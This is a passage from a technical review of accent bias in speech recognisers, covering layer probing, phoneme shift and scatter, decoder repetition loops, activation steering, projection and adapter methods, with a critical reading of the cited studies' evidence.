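The best layer for one kind of speech may also be useless for another. Perez-Toro and colleagues studied German speakers who had both read aloud and talked freely. When trained and tested on read speech, a classifier on Whisper's layer 23 identified 49% of speakers' regions, averaged equally over the nine regions. When trained and tested on free speech, it identified 43%. But when trained on read speech and tested on free speech, it identified only 11%, the same as guessing. A related model that estimated each person's home town had a typical error of 148 kilometres when the training and test speech were of the same kind and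 363 kilometres when they differed. Guessing the average location for everyone would have given an error of 242 kilometres.

Differences in recording length didn't explain the drop. The speakers' tasks also differed. The read recordings were mostly numbers, commands and set sentences, while the free speech was a monologue to an imagined person from the speaker's home region. Still, an auditor who finds accent at layer 23 in read sentences can't assume that the same probe works on phone calls. The probe needs training and testing on the kind of speech the recogniser will transcribe, as well as a test on one kind of speech after training on the other.

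Some newer language models take in audio directly and have no separate encoder to probe. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examines one of them, Gemma-4-12B. Linear probes on its layers detected the dialect region of American speakers only weakly. The recordings were clean, read sentences from a single collection, so the weak result may reflect how little the regional accents differed. If accent is hard to detect in the layers of such models generally, audits of them will have to rely more on error rates.

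## Testing whether encoded accent explains the errors

To find out whether the accent information in a recogniser explains its errors, an auditor has to examine both the speech sounds and what the decoder does with them.

An error gap between groups has three likely sources inside the model. The encoder may place one group's sounds in a different region from everyone else's, so a decoder that learned where "v" usually lies misidentifies that group's "v". The encoder may centre the sounds correctly but scatter them, so some land among the wrong sounds. Or the encoder may represent the sounds accurately and the decoder may still output the wrong words.

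### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an encoder represents each "v" and "w" with a single number. For native speakers, "v" averages −1 and "w" averages +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A decoder that labels everything below 0 a "v" gets 2.3% of these sounds wrong.

If a group's sounds all come out 0.5 higher, their "v" sounds average −0.5 and the decoder misreads 16% of them. It misreads almost none of their "w" sounds, so the overall error rate is 8%. Moving the decoder's cut-off from 0 to 0.5 brings this back to 2.3%.

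Another group has the same averages as the native speakers but a standard deviation of 0.71. The decoder also gets 8% of this group's sounds wrong, and no other cut-off does better. This matches the shifted group's error rate, but only the shifted group benefits from a decoder trained on its speech.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, but the same reasoning gives different predictions for each explanation.

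| Test | Shifted sounds | Scattered sounds | Bad guesses by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for speech sounds on the group's own speech | Its errors fall | Its errors barely change | The group had few extra errors to start with |
| Compare one person's repetitions of a sound | As close together as other people's | Further apart | As close together as other people's |
| Keep the encoder and change the decoder | Gap shrinks if the new decoder has learned the group's speech | Gap mostly remains | Gap changes a lot |
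| Read the wrong words | The same confusions, in the same direction | Varied confusions between similar sounds | Repeated phrases, or fluent text unlike what the person said |

The explanations can also combine, because a decoder relies more on the words it expects when the sound is ambiguous. Scattered sounds will therefore produce some errors that look like bad guesses.

### Shift and scatter in six encoders

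In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) tested directly for shift and scatter. They used voice commands from 951 speakers in the Sonos collection and six encoders: two sizes of WavLM, an English and a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, DeCoAR 2.0, and Whisper medium. They fine-tuned the five self-supervised models (all except Whisper) to transcribe speech from 1,500 Common Voice speakers.

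Alignment software marked where each phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes words) began and ended. The team took 30 examples of each of the 25 most common phonemes from every speaker. They averaged the encoder's output over the middle third of each example, because the edges of a sound blend into neighbouring sounds.

They then trained two kinds of linear probe to identify phonemes. One was trained on a single group, such as only men, and the other on equal numbers of men and women. Both used the same total number of speakers, so neither had an advantage in the amount of data. They repeated everything five times with different speakers and tested the probes on people who weren't in the training data.

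At each encoder's best layer, the balanced probes had a macro-F1 of 0.84 to 0.91. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups was 4.5% to 7.7% for dialect, 2.7% to 4.2% for age, 1.9% to 3.5% for ethnicity and under 1% for gender. Native speakers, adults and white speakers did best with every encoder.

In the later layers, where the probes worked well, this order barely changed when the probe was trained on a different group. If shift were the main problem, a probe trained only on Latino speakers should have worked at least as well on Latino speakers as on native speakers.

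Asian, Latino and native speakers got their best results at many layers from probes trained on similar speakers, though the gain was small and not significant for every encoder. African American speakers did not benefit. Some phonemes benefited much more than others, and these were largely the same in all six encoders, so there does seem to be some shift for particular sounds.

Probes trained on an equal mix of children and adults performed better for everyone, including children, than probes trained only on children. This makes sense only if the two groups' sounds have roughly the same centres and the adults' examples are cleaner.

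To measure scatter, Herron and colleagues calculated how far each example of a phoneme lay from the three nearest examples of that phoneme by the same speaker. They chose this over distance from the speaker's average because a phoneme can form two tight clusters, as "r" did in the later layers of one model. The average then falls between the clusters, so measuring from it would make the phoneme look scattered when it isn't.

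Children had much larger distances than adults, and African American speakers had larger distances than white speakers. Latino and Asian speakers had larger distances than native speakers for most phonemes by the final layers, but results were more mixed in the middle layers. Men and women had about the same distances. The groups with larger distances also did worse with the probes, so the team concluded that both problems exist but scatter is probably the bigger obstacle.

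They also fine-tuned the self-supervised encoders with an extra objective that made speakers easier to identify in a middle layer and harder to identify in a late one. This changed neither the probe results nor the distances. That fits their conclusion, since such training can remove a group's shift, but there is no obvious reason it would make the group's sounds more consistent.

The evidence against a large shift is good but incomplete. The distances compare each speaker only with themselves, and the probes treat everyone in a class alike. If the encoder shifted a Tamil speaker's sounds one way and a Japanese speaker's another, a probe trained on the whole "Asian" class would learn neither position well, and the shift would appear to be absent. Testing narrower groups might reveal more of it.

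The balanced probe is also a generous baseline, because half of its training speakers come from the disadvantaged group, while most real decoders have learned mainly from native speakers. A probe trained only on native speakers is closer to what the group faces in practice, so it would be a better baseline for a probe trained on the group.

Scatter and errors were significantly correlated for every encoder (p < 0.001), but much of the correlation probably comes from differences between phonemes, not between groups. Each data point was one phoneme in one group, and some phonemes are harder than others for everybody.

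Scatter may also come from outside the encoder. The alignment software used an American English dictionary, so it may have misplaced the boundaries more often for other accents. If a speaker says "vest" with a "v" one time and a "w" the next, the software labels both sounds as "v", and the encoder correctly puts them in different places. Herron and colleagues acknowledge the alignment problem and say they have no evidence that scatter causes the errors.

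### Distance from native speech

Another approach is to measure how far a group's speech is from native speech and compare that distance with the group's error rate. *L’accent comme structure géométrique persistante dans les représentations de la parole* (Khaous and Wisniewski, French TALN conference, 2026) does this with the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same passage. The study includes only languages with at least 20 speakers in the archive, which leaves four native varieties of English and 21 other first languages.

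For each word and each layer, they averaged the representations of the American speakers to get a native centre. A speaker's displacement at that layer is:

displacement = average over words of (1 − cos(speaker's representation of the word, native centre for that word))

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, so a speaker whose representation exactly matched the American average would have a displacement of 0.

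At the last encoder layer, first languages with larger displacements tended to have higher error rates. The rank correlation across the 21 languages was 0.846 for Whisper large-v3 and 0.849 for wav2vec 2.0 large, with 95% intervals from about 0.7 to 0.93. The same calculation on a standard summary of the raw sound gave a much weaker correlation, so the relationship depends on how the encoders process the sound.

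The displacement was already present in the first layers. Ranking the languages by displacement gave almost the same order at every layer, with a correlation of at least 0.991 between any two layers. In Whisper, the distances shrank in the early layers and later levelled off. In wav2vec 2.0, they stayed steady until the last few layers, then rose. The two researchers conclude that the encoders never produce an accent-free version of the words, and that the decoder doesn't compensate.

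This result doesn't separate shift from scatter. For representations scaled to the same length, the cosine distance is half the squared distance, and the average squared distance from the native centre has two parts:

average squared distance from native centre = (distance between the group's centre and the native centre)² + average squared distance from the group's own centre

In the "v" and "w" example, the shifted group's displacement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and the scattered group's is 0 + 0.71² = 0.50. The groups also have the same error rate, but they need different remedies. An auditor with the same data could calculate the two parts of each sum separately.

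Khaous and Wisniewski report something close to this. Two speakers with different first languages were at most about 30% further apart than two who shared one, and the difference nearly vanished in the last layers. People who share a first language therefore vary almost as much as people who don't. Some of that variation comes from differences in voice, which may not matter for transcription.

The correlation also doesn't show that displacement causes errors, because other things can produce both. The passage in the archive includes the words "six spoons". If a Vietnamese speaker reads this as "six spoon", the encoder's representation of the word moves away from the native centre. A recogniser that correctly writes "spoon" is then marked wrong, because the reference transcript has "spoons". Less proficient readers will drop endings like this more often, so languages with more of these readers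 will have both larger displacements and higher error rates, even with a perfect recogniser. A shortage of training speech in an accent could also cause both.

The error rates themselves raise another problem.

| Speakers | wav2vec 2.0 large | HuBERT large | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Other native | 7.9% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| All non-native | 19.9% | 13.2% | 18.9% |
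| German | 12.2% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| French | 17.5% | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| Mandarin | 25.8% | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| Arabic | 21.8% | 15.4% | 35.4% |
| Vietnamese | 36.8% | 26.6% | 28.9% |

Whisper did better than HuBERT on Americans and Germans but much worse on Arabic speakers. Whisper base, a smaller version, had an error rate of 5.1% for German speakers and 46.1% for French speakers, a gap that is hard to explain by accent strength. Khaous and Wisniewski ran Whisper with its default settings, so it may have mistaken some recordings for French or Arabic and transcribed them in that language, which would make nearly every word wrong. If so, part of the Whisper correlation reflects misidentified languages. The wav2vec 2.0 correlation is more reliable because that model outputs only English letters.

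Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, provide a counterexample to the claim that displacement leads to errors. They scored how different each first language is from English and compared the scores with error rates in six collections, for Whisper small, Whisper large and two NVIDIA Conformers (Parakeet and Canary v2). Languages further from English generally had higher error rates. For Whisper small, the expected error rate was about 50% higher for the furthest language than for the closest.

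Fair-Speech was the only collection where the pattern reversed. Four listeners in Denmark correctly told its native speakers from its non-native ones only 58.8% of the time, so the native-speaker label is a weak indicator of how these people sound.

All four recognisers separated first languages inside the encoder, and in all four a recording's displacement rose with the distance of the speaker's first language from English. In Canary v2, however, displacement was less closely related to the error rate, and error rates were generally the least sensitive to first language. Its encoder therefore seems to separate accents with less loss of accuracy. The evidence isn't strong, because Cheng and colleagues averaged whole recordings from collections with different texts and microphones, and some of the displacement may reflect those differences instead of accent. But the result shows why an auditor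 can't treat displacement as a measure of unfairness.

### Whether Conformers do worse on non-native speech

Based on their comparison of 24 encoders, Roll and colleagues predicted that Transformers would show smaller gaps between speaker groups. They reasoned that Transformers process accent and gender in the same deep layers as speech sounds, so they may adjust better for the speaker. They cite Roll and Graham (2025), *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, as support.

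Roll and Graham tested ten models: six versions of Whisper, three of NVIDIA's Canary, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Canary and Phi-4 both have Conformer audio encoders, although the 24-encoder comparison counted Phi-4 as a Transformer. For each model, they divided the difference between non-native and native error rates by the native rate. This relative gap tended to rise as models got better at native speech, from 244% for Whisper tiny to 504% for Whisper medium. They report that the effect was most notable in Conformers and that Phi-4 had the largest gap.

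The Canary models and Phi-4 have results for seven collections of recordings, but Whisper has results for only four. The table gives the relative gap from unweighted averages over those four. It also gives error rates on the Speech Accent Archive, the only collection in which native and non-native speakers read the same text.

| Model | Encoder | Relative gap, four collections | Native, Archive | Non-native, Archive | Relative gap, Archive |
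|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | Transformer | 240% | 3.6% | 11.9% | 230% |
| Whisper medium | Transformer | 500% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 360% |
| Whisper large | Transformer | 460% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 370% |
| Phi-4 | Conformer | 920% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 350% |
| Canary-180M-Flash | Conformer | 1,000% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 320% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | Conformer | 760% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 70% |
| Canary-1B | Conformer | 660% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 400% |

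The Conformers look worse than Whisper across the four collections, but the comparison mixes accent with hesitation, grammar and recording conditions. Two of the three collections that supply the non-native speech contain recordings of English learners taking speaking tests or practising online, while all the native speech is read aloud. The two Flash models had error rates above 38% on one of the learner collections, which accounts for much of their gap.

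On the archive, where all speakers read the same words, the difference between designs nearly disappears. Canary-1B had a gap of 3.2 percentage points and Whisper large had a gap of 3.3. Canary-1B-Flash had a small relative gap only because it did worse than the others on native speakers.

Even a consistent difference wouldn't show that the encoder design caused it. Three of the four Conformers are NVIDIA's Canary models, which were trained on 85,000 hours of speech, compared with 680,000 for Whisper. The relative gap also doubled from Whisper tiny to Whisper medium, which have the same design. Canary v2, the least sensitive of the four recognisers that Cheng and colleagues tested, is a Conformer.

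The prediction is weakly supported, since most of the difference in accent depth came from the Whisper models. Roll and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the two designs handle native and non-native speech differently. For now, an auditor has no reason to expect a larger gap from a recogniser just because it has a Conformer encoder.

### When the decoder is at fault

None of these encoder studies could detect errors that begin in the decoder. Herron and colleagues replaced the decoder with a linear probe, and Khaous and Wisniewski did not analyze the decoder's internal states.

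*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* compares nine recognisers with three kinds of decoder. One recogniser, based on wav2vec 2.0, has no language model and outputs the most likely letter at each position. Three are versions of Whisper, whose decoder learned from its training transcripts which words tend to follow one another. Five pass the encoder's output to a large language model already trained on text. One worry was that a language model trained mostly on standard written English would "correct" other ways of speaking.

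The table shows what happened as Whisper got larger. The ratios are between the worst- and best-served groups.

| | Whisper small | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between ethnic groups, Fair-Speech | 4.04 | 3.28 | 3.13 |
| Ratio between accents, Common Voice | 3.23 | 3.15 | 5.34 |
| Error rate, Indian accents | 17.6% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Substituted words, Indian accents | 12.9% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
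| Inserted words, Indian accents | 3.2% | 1.5% | 9.6% |

The larger models substituted fewer words for Indian speakers, so they got better at recognizing what these speakers said. The overall error rate rose only because large-v3 inserted many extra words. An auditor who looked only at the accent ratio might conclude that the encoder had become worse at Indian accents, even though the drop in substitutions suggests it improved.

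The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 19.0% figure runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, because a few recordings can change it greatly. Repetition loops accounted for 213 of the inserted words, and Whisper could output up to 440 tokens per clip, so a single clip could in principle have produced them all. Without the Indian group, the accent ratio would be about 3.7 (13.0% for African accents and 3.6% for Canadian ones), but the African group has only 51 clips.

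The best evidence that the loops come from the decoder is an experiment in which the researchers inserted silence into each recording, equal to 75% of its length. The error rate of large-v3 on Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, and inserted words fell from 9.6% to 2.6%. For speakers from England, the error rate rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, almost entirely because of inserted words. The accents hadn't changed, so the loops can't be a fixed result of how the encoder represents Indian speech. A pause can make a loop more likely, and an unfamiliar accent may too.

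It may be possible to detect such failures from the decoder's internal state. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's decoder to predict whether a transcript was good or bad, and the best one, at layer 22, was right 93.3% of the time. An auditor could use a similar probe to compare how often each group's transcripts go wrong in the decoder, but would need to test it on each group separately.

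The decoder can't explain all of the error gaps between groups of speakers, because the recogniser with no language model also had large ones. Its error rates were 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers on Fair-Speech, and 25.2% for Indian accents and 16.4% for American ones on Common Voice. It had learned to transcribe only from audiobooks, so its gaps may be larger than those of a newer encoder, but a language model can't have caused them.

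*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* concludes that large language models don't amplify racial bias, because one of the five it tested, Granite-8B, had a lower ratio between ethnic groups (2.28) than any version of Whisper. That conclusion depends on comparing the worst group with the best. Between Black and white speakers, all five had a higher ratio than Whisper large-v3 (1.09), ranging from 1.3 for Granite-2B to 3.7 for the smaller Qwen3-ASR. The paper also treats Fair-Speech as if everyone read the same sentences, but the speakers answered broad prompts in their own words, so differences in wording may contribute to these gaps.

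The nine systems differ in encoder, decoder and training data all at once. The paper names encoder design as the main way to improve fairness but acknowledges that it can't fully separate the decoder's effect from that of the training data. To measure the decoder's effect, a researcher would have to keep the encoder fixed.

### An order of tests for an auditor

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because some of them can settle the question before anyone opens the model.

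1. **Sort the errors.** Set the language to English, then count substitutions, deletions and insertions for each group. Recalculate the gap without the clips that contain repetition loops or text in another language. If most of the gap disappears, the decoder is the first thing to fix. If it remains, read the substitutions. As well as mostly sounding like the real words, many of the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues found made no sense in the sentence. Errors like that suggest unclear sounds, since a decoder that was ignoring the audio would usually write something sensible.

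2. **Compare the same words.** Koenecke and colleagues' matched phrases show whether a gap survives when the wording is identical. For a dialect with its own grammar, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* offers a more detailed design. It examines recordings with a dropped final consonant ("tes" for "test"), recordings with a missing "is" or "are", and recordings with both, to see whether the effects add up or multiply. It also checks whether the recogniser wrote the particular word correctly, and allows for some speakers and some words being harder than others.

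3. **Keep the encoder and change the decoder.** *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR* (2026) shows how much this can matter. On non-native speech from L2-ARCTIC, adding a small language model to a recogniser based on WavLM cut its error rate from 25.4% to 18.4% in one test. The same change made a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 slightly worse, raising its rate from 18.5% to 19.6%. An auditor would do this for native speakers too and compare the gaps. With Whisper, it means freezing the encoder and training a simple output layer that maps each position to a letter. If that layer produces the same gap as Whisper's own decoder, the problem probably lies in the encoder or the recordings.

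4. **Train probes for speech sounds on the last encoder layer.** Use the same number of speakers for a probe trained on the group, one trained on native speakers and one trained on both, and test on new people. A clear gain from the group's own probe indicates shift. Report each sound separately, because a large shift in "v" can vanish in an average over 25 sounds. Collections with four or five speakers per first language are too small for this, so an auditor may need to recruit people or merge languages that share the pronunciation in question.

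5. **Measure shift and scatter separately.** Using recordings of the same words, calculate how far the group's centre lies from the native centre and how far its speakers lie from their own centre. Listen to a sample of the most displaced words first. Some will be misreadings or alignment errors, which an auditor should remove before blaming the encoder.

6. **Change something and transcribe again.** Only this step can show cause. One option is to make "what-if" pairs, in which software changes a speaker's accent and keeps everything else the same. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* warns that conventional voice conversion changes the voice but keeps the accent, and that conversion software also tends to alter rhythm and speaking rate. An increase in errors might then come from those changes. The other option is to change the representation inside the model, where early results are mixed.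 *ACES* (2026) reports that partly removing accent information slightly raised both the error rate and the gap, while *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports fewer errors from changes in the middle layers and more from changes in the last ones.

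## Changing the representation to narrow the gap

If a probe can detect a Spanish accent in an encoder's representations, an engineer might try to reduce errors by editing those representations, without retraining the recogniser. Bourrel and colleagues point out that for this to work, the trait has to be readable, the edit has to make later representations resemble those of the better-served group, and the recogniser then has to get more words right. Each of these can hold without the next, so they measured all three.

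### Steering towards the better-served group

The team used recordings from Common Voice and the Speech Accent Archive with Whisper medium, HuBERT large and wav2vec 2.0 large, which each have 24 encoder layers. They first trained linear probes on every layer. The table gives the best macro-F1 on Common Voice, with the layer in brackets.

| Trait | Whisper medium | HuBERT large | wav2vec 2.0 large | Chance |
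|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.941 (9) | 0.939 (12) | 0.924 (10) | 0.500 |
| Accent, five groups | 0.696 (17) | 0.649 (13) | 0.544 (11) | 0.190 |
| Age, five bands | 0.397 (13) | 0.375 (8) | 0.354 (6) | 0.199 |

All three traits were readable, but greater readability didn't come with larger error gaps. Whisper had the most readable accents and an error gap of 3.2 percentage points between Indian or South Asian speakers and speakers from England. Wav2vec 2.0 had the least readable accents and a gap of 16.4 points. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the reverse if accent information caused the errors.

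The team then chose pairs of groups, calling the one with more errors the source and the other the target. The simpler of their two steering directions is the difference between the groups' average representations, or centroids, at one layer:

v = average of the target group's training recordings − average of the source group's training recordings

The second kind of direction comes from the weights of a probe trained to tell the two groups apart. During transcription, the software adds the direction to every position at the chosen layer:

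h′ = h + α × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, means that α alone sets how far the representation moves. Only the source group's recordings get this push.

After a broad search over models, groups, layers and strengths, the team selected 22 settings and transcribed the recordings again with and without steering. The source group's error rate fell in 18 of the 22 reruns. In nine of them the whole 95% interval for the change was below zero, but no rerun lowered the error rate by as much as 0.7 points. The table shows four of the reruns, and its third column gives the share of source recordings that a probe on the next layer assigned to the target group.

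| Model and direction | Source recordings | Assigned to target group | Source error rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, Spanish towards English | 36 | 2.8% → 47.2% | 12.0% → 11.3% | −0.684 |
| HuBERT, teenagers towards forties | 263 | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.6% → 27.2% | −0.440 |
| Whisper, men towards women | 779 | 5.5% → 99.87% | 12.8% → 12.6% | −0.237 |
| wav2vec 2.0, men towards women | 779 | 8.1% → 99.87% | 36.8% → 36.9% | +0.118 |

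The largest improvement narrowed the gap between Spanish and English speakers by 0.684 points, about 8% of the original 8.662. That is about 17 fewer errors in nearly 2,500 words from the Speech Accent Archive, where every speaker reads the same 69 words.

In the last row, steering moved almost every man's recording across the probe's boundary, and the error rate rose. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, so this run is better evidence that steering didn't help than that it did harm. The later layers also undid the change. At the last layer, a probe labelled 39.7% of the men's recordings as female without steering and 40.6% with it. In Whisper, 96.5% were still labelled female at the last layer, but the error rate fell by only a quarter of a point.

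Probe accuracy also did not reliably predict which layer to steer. For gender in Whisper, the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, so a probe can sometimes help narrow the search for a layer to steer.

Picking the most promising settings from a large search tends to exaggerate a method's benefit. Here the selected settings still did very little, which makes the negative result more convincing, but it applies only to this simple form of steering. Adding the same numbers at every position can correct a shift that affects all of a group's sounds equally, but not scatter, or a "v" and an "r" that have moved in different directions. The averages may also contain differences in recording quality or speaking speed, and the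 team included padding in them.

The method also requires knowing the speaker's group before transcribing, so Bourrel and colleagues call it a diagnostic. They warn that treating the better-served group as the target can imply that everyone should sound like that group.

### Larger gains from steering

*Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* describes much larger gains from nearly the same method. A team at the University of Melbourne steered the encoder of Qwen2-Audio for eight accents and reported that error rates fell by 4 to 34 points.

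| Accent | No change | Steering | Fine-tuning | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% | 51 |
| Scottish | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% | 197 |
| Irish | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% | 87 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% | 802 |
| Hindi | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 790 |

The team sensibly estimated the directions from one set of speakers and sentences and tested them on another. But they chose the test recordings so that the unmodified model had transcribed half of them perfectly and made errors on the other half. If the recordings are of similar length, an average error rate of 37% for Canadian speakers means the rate was about 75% on the recordings with errors. A Canadian accent is unlikely to cause that many errors in clearly read sentences. The model may have been responding to the sentence instead of transcribing it, repeating itself or failing in some other way, and almost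 any change to its representation might have stopped this.

Selecting the recordings this way also makes any change to the model look better than it is. Recordings chosen because the model recognised them badly will tend to improve on a second attempt, while those chosen because it recognised them perfectly can only get worse. These effects would roughly cancel out in a natural sample with few bad recordings, but when half the recordings are bad, the improvements are likely to outweigh the losses.

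The researchers tried 128 settings (32 layers at four strengths each) and describe no separate recordings for choosing among them. The three non-native accents come from L2-ARCTIC, where holding out 20% of the speakers leaves about one test voice per accent. The American comparison voices come from a different collection, so the steering direction may also reflect differences in microphones and rooms. The researchers report no error rates for standard-accent speakers, so the results don't show how the gap changed.

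Repeating the test with a random direction of the same length would be the most useful check. If the random direction cut the Canadian error rate nearly as much, accent would have little to do with the improvement. Bourrel and colleagues recommend this control, along with directions calculated from shuffled labels, but neither team ran a complete set of these controls.

Another option is to learn the direction from transcripts instead of from group averages. In *SALSA*, Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between averages are poorly suited to speech, because voices vary so much and because a transcript has to match the audio exactly. They freeze the model and train one vector for each encoder layer to make the correct transcripts more probable.

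With 2,000 training recordings of children, this cut the error rate of IBM's Granite from 28.1% to 12.3% on one collection of children's speech and from 27.9% to 14.5% on another. But on a third collection, the error rate of Qwen2-Audio rose from 30.5% to 38.7%. Yegorova and colleagues didn't compare children with adults in these tests, so the tests don't measure a gap either. Still, the results suggest that adding a fixed vector can help a lot when the vector is trained to get the words right, which is not the goal of a vector that makes one group resemble another on average.

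### Removing accent directions

Projecting out takes information away instead of adding it. In *ACES*, Parekh tested this on wav2vec 2.0 base with 100 Common Voice recordings from each of seven accent groups. A probe on layer 3 supplied eight directions that together distinguished the accents. With these directions as the columns of a grid, U, the edit is:

h′ = h − α U Uᵀ h

The product U Uᵀ h is the part of the representation that lies along the accent directions. Setting α to 1 would remove that part completely, but Parekh used 0.5, which halves it.

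The average error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the worst-served group (Indian) and the best-served (American) widened from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Welsh and Malaysian speakers had the largest increases, at 0.7 and 0.6 points, while the American error rate fell by 0.1. Parekh concludes that the directions that distinguish accents also help distinguish speech sounds, so weakening them reduces accuracy most where it is already low. In a stress test in the same paper, tiny changes to the audio widened the gap slightly more when aimed at the accent directions than at random ones.

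The experiment is weak evidence that accent and speech sounds overlap, though the overlap is plausible because an accent consists largely of different ways of making those sounds. The gap grew because the Indian error rate rose by 0.3 points and the American rate fell by 0.1. If the recordings average ten words, that is three more errors in a thousand words for Indian speakers and one fewer for American speakers. Parekh gives no confidence intervals for this test, and the study covers one model and 700 recordings.

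Halving the components along the accent directions also leaves all the accent information in place. A probe trained on the edited representation could double its weights on those directions and do just as well as before. The experiment shows the effect of distorting that part of the representation. A fuller test would set α to 1 and check that a new probe can no longer predict the accent.

The directions may not have been purely about accent either. Parekh's probe was 96.3% accurate on seven accents, whereas Bourrel and colleagues, using a larger wav2vec 2.0 and the same source of recordings, got a macro-F1 of only 0.544 on five accent groups. The studies' groups and measures differed, which explains some of the discrepancy. But Parekh separated the speakers in the training and validation data only where identifiers were available, so the probe may also have learned individual voices or microphones.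 The directions Parekh calculated from two random halves of the data were about 50 degrees apart, where 0 would mean identical and 90 unrelated, so some of what the edit weakened was probably noise.

### Training an encoder to lose the speaker

Fine-tuning can change the whole encoder, so it might succeed where a single edit fails. One popular method adds two speaker classifiers while the model learns to transcribe. The first, on a middle layer, trains the model to keep information about who is speaking (enhancing training). The second, on a late layer, uses gradient reversal to remove that information (adversarial training). Researchers hope the encoder will use speaker information to interpret the sounds and then discard it before choosing the words.

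Herron and colleagues tested this in their study of speaker-group encoding. For models with 24 layers, they put the classifiers on layers 10 and 21. Enhancing training made gender and age easier to read, and adversarial training made them harder to read in the late layers. Neither had much effect on how easily dialect, ethnicity or native status could be read. This is a problem for the method because error gaps are usually larger for dialect and native status than for gender.

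Part of the reason may be that the classifiers identify individual speakers, and the model receives no labels showing which speakers share an accent. At layer 21 of WavLM, information about native status had moved away from the main directions that distinguish individual speakers, but it was still present. Herron and colleagues suggest trying an adversary that targets accent labels, which might remove more of it.

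As described earlier, Herron and colleagues also found that the same training didn't reduce scatter. Both of these studies measured what the representations contain. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, measured word errors directly. They trained a single linear layer to transcribe from each layer of seven self-supervised encoders and Whisper medium, using the Sonos and Fair-Speech voice commands. For each trait, they calculated:

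bias = average over groups of |group's error rate − overall error rate|

Children and non-native speakers had higher error rates from the first layers on. In general, the layers with the fewest errors overall also had the largest differences between groups. Some of this is unavoidable, because the gap can't be large at a layer where nearly every word is wrong for everyone.

The team then fine-tuned the encoders to transcribe, with and without the two speaker classifiers. Error rates fell, particularly in later layers, but the bias measure hardly changed in either case. If the absolute differences stay the same while the average error rate falls, the relative gap widens.

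Herron and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the gap and that fine-tuning struggles to remove it. Their evidence includes a model pretrained only on French, which had the same pattern of errors on non-native English as the others, so a shortage of Indian or Spanish-accented English in pretraining can't explain its gap. However, the linear layers learned from English speech, and six of the eight dialect classes in that collection are native. Non-native pronunciation may also vary more, which would make any encoder represent it less consistently.

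### An adapter that separates voice from words

The best evidence for changing the representation comes from Kian Shamsaie and Iman Modarressi of People Make Things. Their paper, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, describes a set of synthetic recordings called TRIAD and a repair called ORCA. In TRIAD's 28,800 recordings, 24 voices (two genders, three age bands and four accents) all say the same 120 sentences in each of ten speaking styles, such as cheerful or whispered, so differences in wording can't explain differences between the voices.

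For each encoder they found the eight directions that best separate the sentences and the eight that best separate the voices. They then measured how much the two sets overlap, using the angles θ between them:

leakage = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₈) / 8

Leakage is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Among ten encoders it ranged from 0.29 for WavLM to 0.56 for NVIDIA's Parakeet. Under simplifying assumptions, Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that if a linear output layer uses only the sentence directions, the mean squared difference between two groups' average outputs is:

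δ² × leakage / 8

where δ is the distance between the groups' average representations. Across the ten encoders, leakage and the measured differences had a correlation of 0.93.

The proof is about average outputs, though, and a group whose problem is scatter can have more errors even if its average output matches everyone else's. Leakage therefore measures only one kind of problem, and possibly the less important one, given what the studies of speech sounds found.

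ORCA is an adapter, a small trainable network added to a frozen encoder. It has 1.9 million weights and calculates a correction to each representation. Training brings the representations of recordings of the same sentence closer together, and separately does the same for recordings that share a voice or a style. It also penalises overlap between the sentence, voice and style information. Each training batch draws equally on all 24 voices. Unlike adversarial training, ORCA keeps the information about the speaker and is designed to store it separately from the words.

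On WavLM, ORCA cut leakage from 0.29 to 0.08. Shamsaie and Modarressi then tested it on real conversations from the Edinburgh corpus, where error rates fell for every accent group. The highest rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% and the lowest from 16.1% to 14.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 12.6 to 8.6 points. Without the overlap penalty the gap was 10.4 points, so the penalty accounts for nearly half of the reduction in the gap. The rest probably comes from the additional training and its balanced mix of voices.

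That is a much larger change than steering or projecting out achieved, and results didn't get worse for the best-served speakers. But the test used WavLM with a simple output layer trained on audiobooks, not a complete recogniser. On Whisper large-v3, ORCA cut leakage from 0.51 to 0.11 but didn't change the transcripts, so it didn't reduce Whisper's errors. The adapter was trained on balanced samples from labelled speech collections. The study's labelled collections include the Edinburgh corpus, so ORCA may have trained on some of the same accents, or even the same people, as in the test.

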